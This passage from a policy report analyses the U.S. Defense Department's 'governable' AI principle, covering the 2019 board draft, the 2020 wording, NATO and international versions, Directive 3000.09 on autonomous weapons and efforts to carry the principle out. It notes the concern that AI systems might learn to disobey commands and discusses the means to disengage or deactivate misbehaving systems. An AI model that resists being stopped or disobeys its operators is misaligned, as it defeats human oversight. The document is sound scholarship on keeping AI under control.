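4. A higher bar could constrain the department.
5. Still, it is "not unreasonable" to worry that AI systems might learn to disobey commands.

The board gave this as its reason for framing the principle as it did. It evidently wanted some requirement because of the fifth point, but avoided the strictest one because of the fourth.

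The second point is true, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. Equal treatment also makes sense in some cases. Suppose a missile uses AI to tell a tank from a bus in its last two seconds of flight. No operator could usefully intervene in that time, and a radio link added for this might give the enemy something to jam or hijack. A strict rule would then forbid the AI missile while allowing an older one that is more likely to hit a bus by mistake.

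But the argument works only if AI systems and shells are alike in the relevant way, and the footnote's first point is that they may not be. People accept that a shell can't be recalled because it lands within minutes and they can predict fairly well where, so when they decide to fire, they are also deciding on the result. An AI system might operate for weeks, meet situations nobody foresaw and, in some designs, change through learning. The person who launched it decided much less about what it would eventually do, so there is more reason to want a way of stopping it later. A higher bar for such a system would reflect a real difference in risk.

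The comparison also applies to far fewer systems than the principle does. The five principles cover combat and non-combat systems alike, and the board expected that most systems combining AI with autonomy would have nothing to do with lethal force. A program that ranks officers for promotion has no point of no return comparable to a missile launch. The footnote contains no reason not to require a complete off switch for that program, or for one that orders spare parts. The board could have required complete disablement and exempted munitions after release, or let a named official grant exceptions. Instead it wrote one rule for all systems and based it on the hardest case.

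Even for weapons, there were options between full recall and no safeguard at all. An appendix to the same document quotes the department's Law of War Manual, whose list of possible precautions for people who use autonomous weapons includes a mechanism that deactivates the weapon after a certain period. The Arms Control Association had asked the board for automatic deactivation of any autonomous system that loses contact with its operators. Both measures limit how long an error can last, though neither lets a person call the weapon back.

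It is also unclear whether the principle has the effect intended in the footnote. Read literally, it means there should be a way to disengage or deactivate every deployed AI system that misbehaves, but there is no way to do this for a missile that is beyond anyone's reach and has no cut-off of its own. Perhaps "should" leaves room for exceptions. Or perhaps "deployed systems" means a whole model of missile, in which case the department could comply by withdrawing the remaining stock after one had gone astray, though that would be as slow as the vehicle recalls in the 2016 report. The board may also have written the footnote for the earlier wording, since it amended the principle only on the day of the vote.

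The board's broader aims help to explain its caution. It wrote in the conclusion of its main report that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities". A universal off switch would have restricted them, though perhaps only slightly for most systems.

### A requirement without an inspector

The proposal answered two more of the five questions than the White House sentence of 2016 did. It stated an ability and a trigger, and an engineer could design to both. But the principle itself doesn't name anyone who must act. Two of the board's 12 recommendations come closer. One says the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center should assess how the department applies the principles, and the other says a steering committee under the deputy secretary should ensure that AI projects are consistent with them. The principle also specifies no test that a governable system must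 pass and no consequence for failing one. Testing would have been hard in any case. Another appendix, drawing on work by the research organization MITRE, reports that the department lacked tools for validating machine learning models.

In *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, Morgan Dwyer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raised a related question: whether the department should treat the principles as strict requirements or as flexible features that a project could trade against others. The question was pressing because an earlier study by the board had urged the department to maximize the speed of software development and to replace strict requirements with lists of desired features. Developers working from such a list would have to weigh an off switch against everything else that users want by the next release.

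The secretary of defense could accept, change or reject the board's text. "This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy," Schmidt said at the October meeting, according to FedScoop. He added that he did not know what the response would be.

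## The Defense Department's 2020 principle and its international copies

The board's proposed principles, which the department had been free to ignore, became binding policy four months after the board's vote. Defense Secretary Mark Esper approved them in a memorandum that the department released on February 24, 2020, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good, not evil* (2020).

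GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* described the official list as "just about identical" to the board's. The five headings are indeed the same, but the department reworded every principle under them. These are the changes to "governable":

| | Board's proposal, 2019 | Department's principle, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "DoD AI systems should be designed and engineered" | "The Department will design and engineer AI capabilities" |
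| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How to stop a system | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| When to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

### Whether the duty grew, shrank or moved

The new subject came with a stronger duty, as "should" became "will". The board had only described systems that somebody ought to build, while the new sentence assigns the work to "the Department". That term is still too broad to show clearly who must act, since it includes every program manager, laboratory and command that might be at fault. The U.S. Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the focal point for coordinating implementation, but did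 not make it answerable for any particular system.

The department's wording may also have shifted the duty from the AI systems to the department. The board's sentence clearly required the systems to possess the necessary abilities, but in the department's sentence, "while possessing the ability" could describe either the AI capabilities or the department itself. Suppose analysts at several bases use a program that sorts satellite images, and it starts to mislabel hospitals. If the program must possess the ability, engineers have to build in a way to halt it. If only the department must possess it, an order telling every base to stop using the program would be enough. The first reading is more natural in a sentence about design, and Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* adopted it.

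Replacing "harm or disruption" with "consequences" made the duty wider and harder to check. A program that routes supply trucks through a different town might bring the shops there more business, an unintended consequence that no engineer needs to avoid. Somebody therefore has to decide which consequences matter. The board had partly done this by defining harm in a footnote, but the 2020 principle has no such definition.

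Removing "escalatory" did not change which behavior should lead someone to stop a system, since the word was redundant, but it removed the principle's only reference to escalation. The broader word "consequences" partly makes up for this. For example, a jamming system might work exactly as designed and still provoke an adversary into firing. The department should try to detect and avoid that escalation because it would be an unintended consequence. However, the requirement for a means of stopping the system would not apply, because the system's behavior would be intended.

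The deletion of "human or automated" looks like the most important change, and Air Force Times expected that it could be contentious. It removed the principle's only mention of a human but barely changed the minimum an engineer has to build, since a timer that shuts a missile down is still enough. The result is close to the board's draft before Danny Hillis objected to it, so the compromise the board reached in public lasted four months.

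The deletion gives only weak support to someone who wants a human override and argues that the department withdrew the board's permission for automatic stops, because the department removed both words together. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the center's director, also said that the final language kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's recommendations, which suggests that an automatic stop was still acceptable.

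### The official explanation

Air Force Times reported that Shanahan attributed most of the rewording to lawyers, who wanted to make sure the language was appropriate for the department. He gave no separate reason for dropping "human or automated". Under "traceable", the board wanted technical experts to understand how AI systems work, and Shanahan pointed out that the department had gone further by extending this to all "relevant personnel".

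His explanation of "governable", that there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, leaves out who or what should do it. According to PBS, Shanahan told reporters that the principles were deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers. That is a fair reason for not prescribing a particular kind of switch, but a weaker one for not saying whether a person must be able to use it, since that question remains relevant when the technology changes. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", but she singled out the word "appropriate", which does not appear in the governable principle.

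Reporters described the principle differently. The Washington Times (2020) reported that under the new policy a human monitor could override the AI "at all times". Courthouse News' *Military Unveils Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Warfare* said "governable" meant that the technology can be stopped if it behaves in unintended ways. The Courthouse News account is accurate, while the Washington Times described a much stronger rule, somewhat like the one Hillis had unsuccessfully asked for.

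### What the rest of the list shows

None of the edits added accountability to the fifth principle, "governable", probably because the first principle, "responsible", already covered it. Under "responsible", the Defense Innovation Board had written that human beings should remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The department kept this principle and assigned the responsibility to its own personnel. Requiring someone to answer for a system under "governable" would have repeated that demand. Two other principles narrow the meaning further, since "traceable" covers the records and methods that an auditor would examine and "reliable" covers testing. That leaves "governable" to cover how a system behaves in use and what happens when it misbehaves, and the principle provides two ways of stopping such a system without mentioning any official.

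The department cut "outcomes" from the first principle. Personnel are now responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but no principle expressly makes them answer for the results. Perhaps the lawyers did not want to promise that people would answer for results they could not foresee. The cut weakened accountability under "responsible" without moving any of it to "governable".

The principles could reasonably be read together instead. To stop a program that wrongly flags vehicles as hostile, an operator must understand it well enough to notice the error, know its defined use, have the responsibility to act and have a working control. Each of these requirements comes from a different principle. On this view, a governable system is one that an answerable person can stop, which is closer to human override than the fifth principle alone. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration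 on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, read a later international text with much of the same wording this way. They call its elements "mutually reinforcing" and think they should be considered as a whole. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop that text.

This is sound advice for a program manager, because an off switch is of little use if no one is responsible for pressing it. But principles can depend on one another and still have different requirements. A manager who installs a timer but names no responsible official has met the fifth principle and broken the first. Meeting both doesn't guarantee a human override either. The first principle requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and they might judge it appropriate to launch a weapon that nobody can recall.

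The fifth principle does not require evidence that a stop mechanism works, but the "reliable" principle partly does. It requires the department to test the safety of its AI capabilities throughout their life cycles, and a stop mechanism is plainly a safety feature. However, the tests need only cover a system's "defined uses". A system is most likely to need stopping when it is operating outside those uses, so it could pass every required test without anyone having tried the stop mechanism under those conditions.

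### NATO's "governability"

In October 2021, NATO adopted six principles for using AI in defense. A law journal note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), calls them "substantially similar" to the Defense Department's. That is true of the list of principles, but NATO changed the clause on stopping a system in three ways.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy extended the principle to cover how members use AI as well as how they develop it. It also required "appropriate human-machine interaction", restoring the reference to people that the Defense Department had removed. That phrase does not require a human override, because a screen that keeps an operator informed is also a form of interaction.

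The third change weakened the demand. NATO asks for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when systems show unintended behavior. The American text gave only those two options, whereas NATO gives them as examples. If a drone's navigation software began to drift, its operators could slow it down, restrict it to a smaller area or send a second drone to check its position. Any of these might be more sensible than switching off an aircraft in flight. But a member could also argue that it had met the principle with a system it could slow down or restrict but not stop.

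NATO was clearer than the Defense Department about accountability. Under its separate principle of "Responsibility and Accountability", "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". This supports the narrower reading of "governable", since the allies worked from a very similar list and named accountability in a different principle.

NATO members committed to ensuring that their AI applications follow the principles, which NATO describes as a baseline for allies. NATO's revised AI strategy kept all six principles and added that allied testing facilities need to be able to determine whether an application complies. Such testing would supply some of the missing evidence, but the strategy does not describe a test for governability.

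### The Political Declaration

The State Department took the clause beyond NATO on February 16, 2023, when it unveiled a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. The law journal note describes the declaration as internationalizing the Defense Department's and NATO's texts.

The first version of the declaration repeated the 2020 clause almost exactly, though the declaration does not use the word "governable". Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists its guidelines. One asked states to design military AI capabilities "so that they possess" two abilities: to notice and prevent unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate" a system in use that starts to misbehave. The words "so that they possess" made clear that these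 abilities belonged to the AI, which the grammar of the 2020 sentence had left in doubt. A further sentence added other safeguards.

In November 2023 the United States issued a revised version, in which this guideline became paragraph J. States should now implement "appropriate safeguards" against failures, such as the ability to notice and prevent unintended consequences and the ability to respond when a system misbehaves, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Stopping a system is therefore one example of a response, and the ability to respond is itself one example of a safeguard. A government that relied on careful testing and had no means of stopping a particular system could say that it had followed paragraph J if it considered testing an appropriate safeguard.

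The revision also reduced the references to people. The February version said states should maintain human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, and exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing and using military AI. Neither phrase appears in the November version's ten measures. Accountability is still in the opening paragraph, which calls for military use of AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". As in the earlier texts, accountability is separate from the clause on stopping a system.

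Steene and Jenks argue that safeguards should be stricter when the possible failure is more serious. Their example for paragraph J is a space rocket with AI that monitors the flight and destroys the vehicle if something goes wrong, since the AI can react much faster than a person. They therefore consider an automatic stop sufficient, and sometimes better than one triggered by a person. They also quote a description of the declaration under which high-consequence applications must be "capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". That is a firmer commitment than paragraph J, which makes deactivation optional even for the most dangerous systems.

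### Who has endorsed it, and where it stands

The declaration is not legally binding, and critics objected to that from the start. The law journal note quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, who called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

As of October 2023, the United States had not announced any endorsements by other governments. By November 1, 32 states had endorsed the declaration, and later that month the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 besides the United States. The softer wording may have made the declaration easier to sign, although the timing could equally reflect months of diplomacy. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China was absent.

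By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the pledge. That month the State Department hosted their first plenary meeting, and they planned three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) reported that in October the deputy secretary of defense put the number at almost 60. Later endorsers included Ukraine, Israel and New Zealand.

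In 2026 the declaration's standing is doubtful. The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but it has turned against agreements of this kind. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, draws a stark contrast between the current position and earlier American leadership. It quotes the Trump administration, which warned of a "global governance regime" when explaining its vote against a UN resolution on AI.

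In February 2026 the summit series that began in The Hague met in A Coruña, Spain. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that about a third of the countries attending agreed to a new document, and that both the United States and China declined. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements soon afterwards, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. The A Coruña document is separate from the Political Declaration, so declining it did not cancel the American endorsement of 2023. But the United States wrote the Political Declaration, hosted its first plenary and helped chair its working groups, so the other endorsing states would probably find it hard to develop the text much further without American interest.

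## The weapons directive: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the State Department dropped from its declaration in November 2023, is older than the Defense Department's AI principles. It comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which considered the new text inadequate, agreed that it did not radically change the old one.

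### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Because this definition depends on the operator's role, a weapon can meet it without AI. A gun turret that fires at anything approaching above a set speed would qualify, even with forty-year-old software.

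The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, used the term "human operator", which the new definition shortens to "operator". The department had also cut "human" from the governable principle in 2020, but cutting it from this definition did not change the meaning, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles belong to this category, even though nobody can steer them after launch. The crew has to follow procedures that make the missile's seeker likely to find only the chosen targets.

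An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, by contrast, picks its own targets but lets an operator "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is a fairly strong human override, but the directive doesn't require it for other kinds of autonomous weapons.

The directive covers non-lethal weapons as well as lethal ones. It leaves out mines and cyber capabilities, along with unarmed vehicles and all other systems that are not weapons. It applies only within the Defense Department, so it would not govern an armed drone that the CIA operated.

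### Judgment over force and the power to stop

The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment".

People can exercise most of this judgment before a weapon fires. Suppose an officer wants to destroy the radars around an enemy airfield with drones that search for radar signals and dive on the source. The officer studies how the drones recognize a radar, learns that a civilian airport nearby emits a similar signal, draws the search area to exclude the airport, limits the search to 20 minutes and launches. That much judgment might satisfy the directive even if the drones carry no radio receiver. But without a receiver, the officer cannot call off the attack if a family parks beside one of the radars a minute after launch.

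Conversely, an operator might have an override that halts an automatic gun at any moment but very little basis for deciding when to use it, because the screen shows only dots and the operator has no training in how the gun chooses among them.

The standard is about whether people understand and decide on the use of force. That is more than having a name on a form, but it does not necessarily include the power to stop a weapon in flight. The standard therefore doesn't match any of the three readings of "governable".

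Officials and commentators often describe the directive's standard as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such statement. Horowitz (2025) had already complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and think tanks keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist.

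The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard as requiring that commanders and operators be able, in practice, to understand a system, intervene in it and override it. The armed services may apply the standard that way, but this reading goes beyond the directive's text, which makes operator supervision optional.

### How an attack has to end

The directive is more concrete about ending an attack than about judgment. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

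In the radar example, a drone that found nothing in 20 minutes would have to break off, perhaps by crashing in an empty field, or ask an operator for more time. If jamming cut its radio link, it could only break off.

This trigger is easier to build than one based on the 2020 principle's "unintended behavior", because a clock and a navigation receiver can detect when it is met. It also catches fewer failures. If a drone mistakes an ambulance's radio for a radar inside the search area and within the 20 minutes, neither instrument will register a problem. The clause also mentions "environmental and operational constraints", so a commander could set other limits, but the drone would need sensors that can detect when it has crossed them.

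The "or" has the same effect here as in the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 proposal. A weapon that always stops by itself complies, and so does one that requests human input first. The clause doesn't require either weapon to let the operator initiate a stop.

A separate clause does require the controls of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to offer trained operators "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions". For a gun on a ship's deck, this probably means a real off switch, because the gun stays near its operator. For a missile, the clause requires much less. It doesn't list the functions or require the controls to work after launch, so it might be enough for the crew to be able to turn the missile's search mode on or off before firing.

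For weapons that need senior approval, tests must also show that the system can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behavior that appears in later use. Such a correction may help on the next mission but will rarely help during the mission in which the behavior appears.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote in a letter to the defense secretary that the directive ensures weapons "allow for termination" (Gallego 2026). That summary is accurate if "termination" includes the weapon ending its own attack.

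### The senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the weapon is fielded for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

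Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will end an engagement or seek input when it can't stay within its limits, and that the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must verify that the controls, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment, and that operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the officials refuse approval, the instruction in the directive's flow chart is "Do not develop or field the system." A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

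The directive answers all five questions better than any other document discussed so far. It names the officials who must act, describes the required abilities, sets a trigger, requires evidence and provides a consequence. However, an auditor who confirmed that three officials had signed and that tests had taken place would still struggle to show that the officials had approved too little human judgment, because the directive sets no minimum for what is "appropriate".

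Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and vessels, or deployed drones against incoming objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

The exemption for supervised weapons gives designers a reason to include an override. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs senior approval unless an operator can intervene while it is firing. The exemption does not require designers to include an override, and the incentive disappears if the gun is meant to fire at people.

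The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has enacted a provision on the notification of waivers, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The public can't tell how strictly officials apply the review process. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic warned that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of adequately controlling them.

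### Whether the directive made "governable" binding

The 2023 revision added the text of all five AI ethical principles, including "governable", to the directive. The directive now states that AI capabilities in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be consistent with" those principles.

The secretary's 2020 memorandum had already bound the department to the principle. The revision added procedures for carrying it out, at least for weapons. The under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief digital and AI officer must work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. Before development, the three reviewers must verify that plans exist to ensure consistency with the principles. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon's use of AI will be consistent with them. If an AI weapon had no means of disengagement or deactivation, the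 reviewers would have a written reason to reject it.

"Governable" therefore became more enforceable for weapons, but its meaning stayed the same. A timer that ends an attack still satisfies it. A homing missile that uses AI to recognize the tank its operator chose must be consistent with the principle, but it is semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need review by the three officials. An autonomous weapon that runs on fixed rules without AI doesn't fall under the principle, although the directive's clauses on ending engagements still apply to it.

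The directive is clearer than the principle about what "unintended" means. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target, so an investigator would know whose intention to look for. But the definition covers only the use of force, so it doesn't settle whether a drone that wanders off course without firing has shown "unintended behavior".

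### The Geneva dispute over "appropriate"

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts particular kinds of weapons. Many participants wanted a standard of "meaningful human control", but the United States preferred its own directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

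Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, explained this preference in the American delegation's opening statement that April. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. "Meaningful human control" is subjective, which makes it hard to understand.
2. The relationship between people and a weapon extends through the weapon's development and use.
3. That relationship is therefore not confined to the moment when someone decides to engage a target.
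4. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a more useful phrase for a relationship of this kind.

The delegation also argued at the meeting that no standard could be "one size fits all", according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks. An August 2018 US paper, which the Congressional Research Service (2022) quotes, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and kinds of warfare. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the talks, says the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

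The complaint that "meaningful" is subjective is true, but it applies equally to "appropriate". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the two phrases as similarly ambiguous. The point about timing is much stronger. The officer with the radar-hunting drones made the important decisions before launch, while someone who has four seconds to approve each shot at a console may have control only in name. This is a reason to require judgment at the earlier stages, but it does not show that human control during the attack is unnecessary, and a rule could require both.

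A state could accept that a torpedo and a patrol drone need different levels of human judgment and still set a minimum required for any attack. Reaching Critical Will objected that the United States had not made clear where that minimum lay.

Supporters of "meaningful human control" were more specific. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) wanted people to keep such control over target selection and "every individual attack". An inspector can check this by asking who chose a given target. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the Geneva meeting that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force, and that some added a word such as "meaningful" to stress that the control should be real. "Control" also covers a case that "judgment" misses, where someone correctly concludes after launch that an attack should stop and needs a way to stop it.

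The main objection to the campaign's version is that it would rule out any weapon that selects its own targets, however carefully a commander had limited it. The campaign accepted this because it wanted a ban. But some defensive systems must react to a salvo of missiles faster than a person can approve each shot. Meier said that existing defenses such as Patriot and Aegis were not lethal autonomous weapons and so were outside the debate. That doesn't answer the objection, because supervised systems for this kind of defense count as autonomous weapons under the directive itself.

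"Individual attack" is not perfectly clear either. If a commander launches fifty drones with one order, that might count as one attack or fifty. Advocates of control would need to settle this before their standard could work as a test.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that a ban based on the technology of the day made little sense because technology changes, and that delegates should examine the human's role in lethal engagements. Both rival phrases are attempts to define that role. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", lets each military set the level for itself, which probably explains much of its appeal to the United States and much of the opposition to it.

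### The draft rules in Geneva

By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from a text that an expert group had been drafting, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The draft used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the rival nouns "judgement" and "control" and kept a version of the American adjective "appropriate". In consultations early that year, one delegation proposed prohibiting systems that allowed for neither this nor meaningful human control, Reaching Critical Will reported. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, a United Nations transcript shows.

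The group's chair had hoped to send the finished text to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will. Stop Killer Robots called that conference an "inflection point" for turning common understandings into action. Ten years earlier the United States, represented by Meier, had proposed a more modest, nonbinding document on how states should review new weapons.

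A draft text does not bind American weapons programs. But if states turn it into rules, they will have to decide what "judgment" and "control" require. A rule requiring the power to intervene during an attack would go further than the directive.

### The update that was due in September 2026

The directive is under revision. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadline fell on September 3.

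In early December there was still no public sign of a new version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's latest plans for a command to unite its drone efforts but did not mention one. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. The 2023 version remains the latest public one, and nobody outside the government can tell whether its safeguards will survive.

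In a letter dated a week after the order, Gallego warned that a rushed update could weaken testing and human judgment and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He asked, among other things, how the department would prevent adversaries from manipulating hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents. The department had not replied when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. Horowitz was less concerned and told NOTUS that the military would want its weapons to be reliable.

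Much of the public debate that July was about definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued that the directive's test already fits software that selects targets and assigns drones to strike them, but that people still apply it to the drone or missile instead. They wanted the definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside one munition or commands many.

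This would close a gap, because a commander may exercise careful judgment over each drone's design but very little over the program that directs all of them. But Bondar and Mande also proposed a much broader scope, writing that the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". A program that only forwards sensor data might meet that description without selecting a target. Their proposal also makes stopping more complicated, since switching off the commanding software would not necessarily recall drones that already have their orders.

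Tan preferred to clarify the existing terms, starting with "specific target group". The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, which an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. In Tan's scenario, a brigade sends a drone swarm against such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected or have begun to choose targets themselves.

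The swarm needs no senior review if it is still semi-autonomous, but it probably does if it selects its own targets. The directive sets no limit on how far a group can disperse, or how old the sighting can be, before the operator's choice no longer applies.

Congress might define the central standard before the Pentagon does. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on June 10. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add requirements that human operators be able to supervise the systems, intervene or terminate their operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The systems would also have to record how they selected targets. The House committee's version leaves more of this to the Pentagon.

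NOTUS objected that the Senate text still did not explain what human judgment would look like. The criticism is fair because the list mostly describes controls and records, and an operator could have all of them and still understand too little to use them well. But an inspector could test for manual control, and requiring it would create a legal duty to provide the override that the directive merely encourages for some defensive weapons.

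## How the Defense Department carried the principle out

The three senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 never see most of the department's AI. For example, a program that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox has to be governable under the 2020 principle but doesn't need their review. Engineers working on systems like this encounter the principle mainly through Responsible AI, the program the department began in 2021 to put its AI ethical principles into practice.

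### From five principles to 64 tasks

In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum and set out six "foundational tenets" for applying them, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The tenets are governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, the AI ecosystem and the workforce.

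None of the tenets defines "governable" more closely, because they cover how the department organizes the work. The tenet on requirements is still important, because vendors build what the requirements document specifies, and an off switch that appears only in a list of principles is easy to leave out.

CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* describes the principles as "not quite sufficient" to guide development, purchasing and operations. In June 2022 the department released a more specific plan, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It groups 64 lines of effort by tenet and assigns them to particular organizations and offices. Most of this work was preparation, such as developing the tools and processes that project teams would later need.

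Under the plan, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, issues guidance and policy. The components, meaning the armed services and defense agencies, carry them out and have to find the people and resources themselves. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks components finished was designating or hiring Responsible AI leads. This is an improvement on the 2020 principle, which named only "the Department", because an inspector can find a lead. But the lead's job is to support the other lines of effort, which doesn't make the lead answerable for any one system.

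### Worksheets for vendors

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had begun working on the principles earlier, in March 2020, within weeks of their adoption. It released its guidelines on November 15, 2021. Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* quotes a technical director at the unit who called them "a step-by-step framework" for companies and program managers. The guidelines consist of worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system, with questions about possible harms, performance metrics and plans for mitigating errors.

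Eleven vendors tried the worksheets in 2022. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, the unit's own account of the trial, reports that some first answers were too short to show whether a program complied. One vendor was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias until the unit promised confidentiality and agreed to accept only a description of its metrics. Most vendors that reached the deployment stage were slow or hesitant to share how they ran and updated their models.

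Monitoring was the most serious problem for the "governable" principle. The Defense Innovation Unit found that in many cases the department had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a vendor's system and depended on the vendor to do it. Military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring after deployment. As far as the unit knew, nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited an AI system in use. The department might therefore learn of a fault in a deployed system only if the vendor chose to report it.

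The worksheets were recommendations, although a contract could oblige a vendor to complete them. The unit also wrote that a successful process meant a team had raised and documented its problems, not necessarily that it had resolved them. By that standard, a vendor could record that its system had no way to return to an earlier version and do nothing more about it. This leniency is reasonable because vendors who expect a penalty for admitting a weakness will probably not disclose it. But it means that a completed worksheet shows only that a team discussed a control, not that the control works.

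### What the toolkit asks for

In 2023 the CDAO published a much longer set of questions, DoD's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, which covers a project from the first idea to retirement. The office presents it as a way to translate the five principles into concrete metrics and technical processes. The items closest to "governable" are spread over several stages, some of them in a companion page, DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*:

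| Stage | What a team has to consider |
|---|---|
| Ideation | How much human involvement the system needs, and when its decisions require human approval |
| Before development | Whether there is a process for rollback, stoppage or both |
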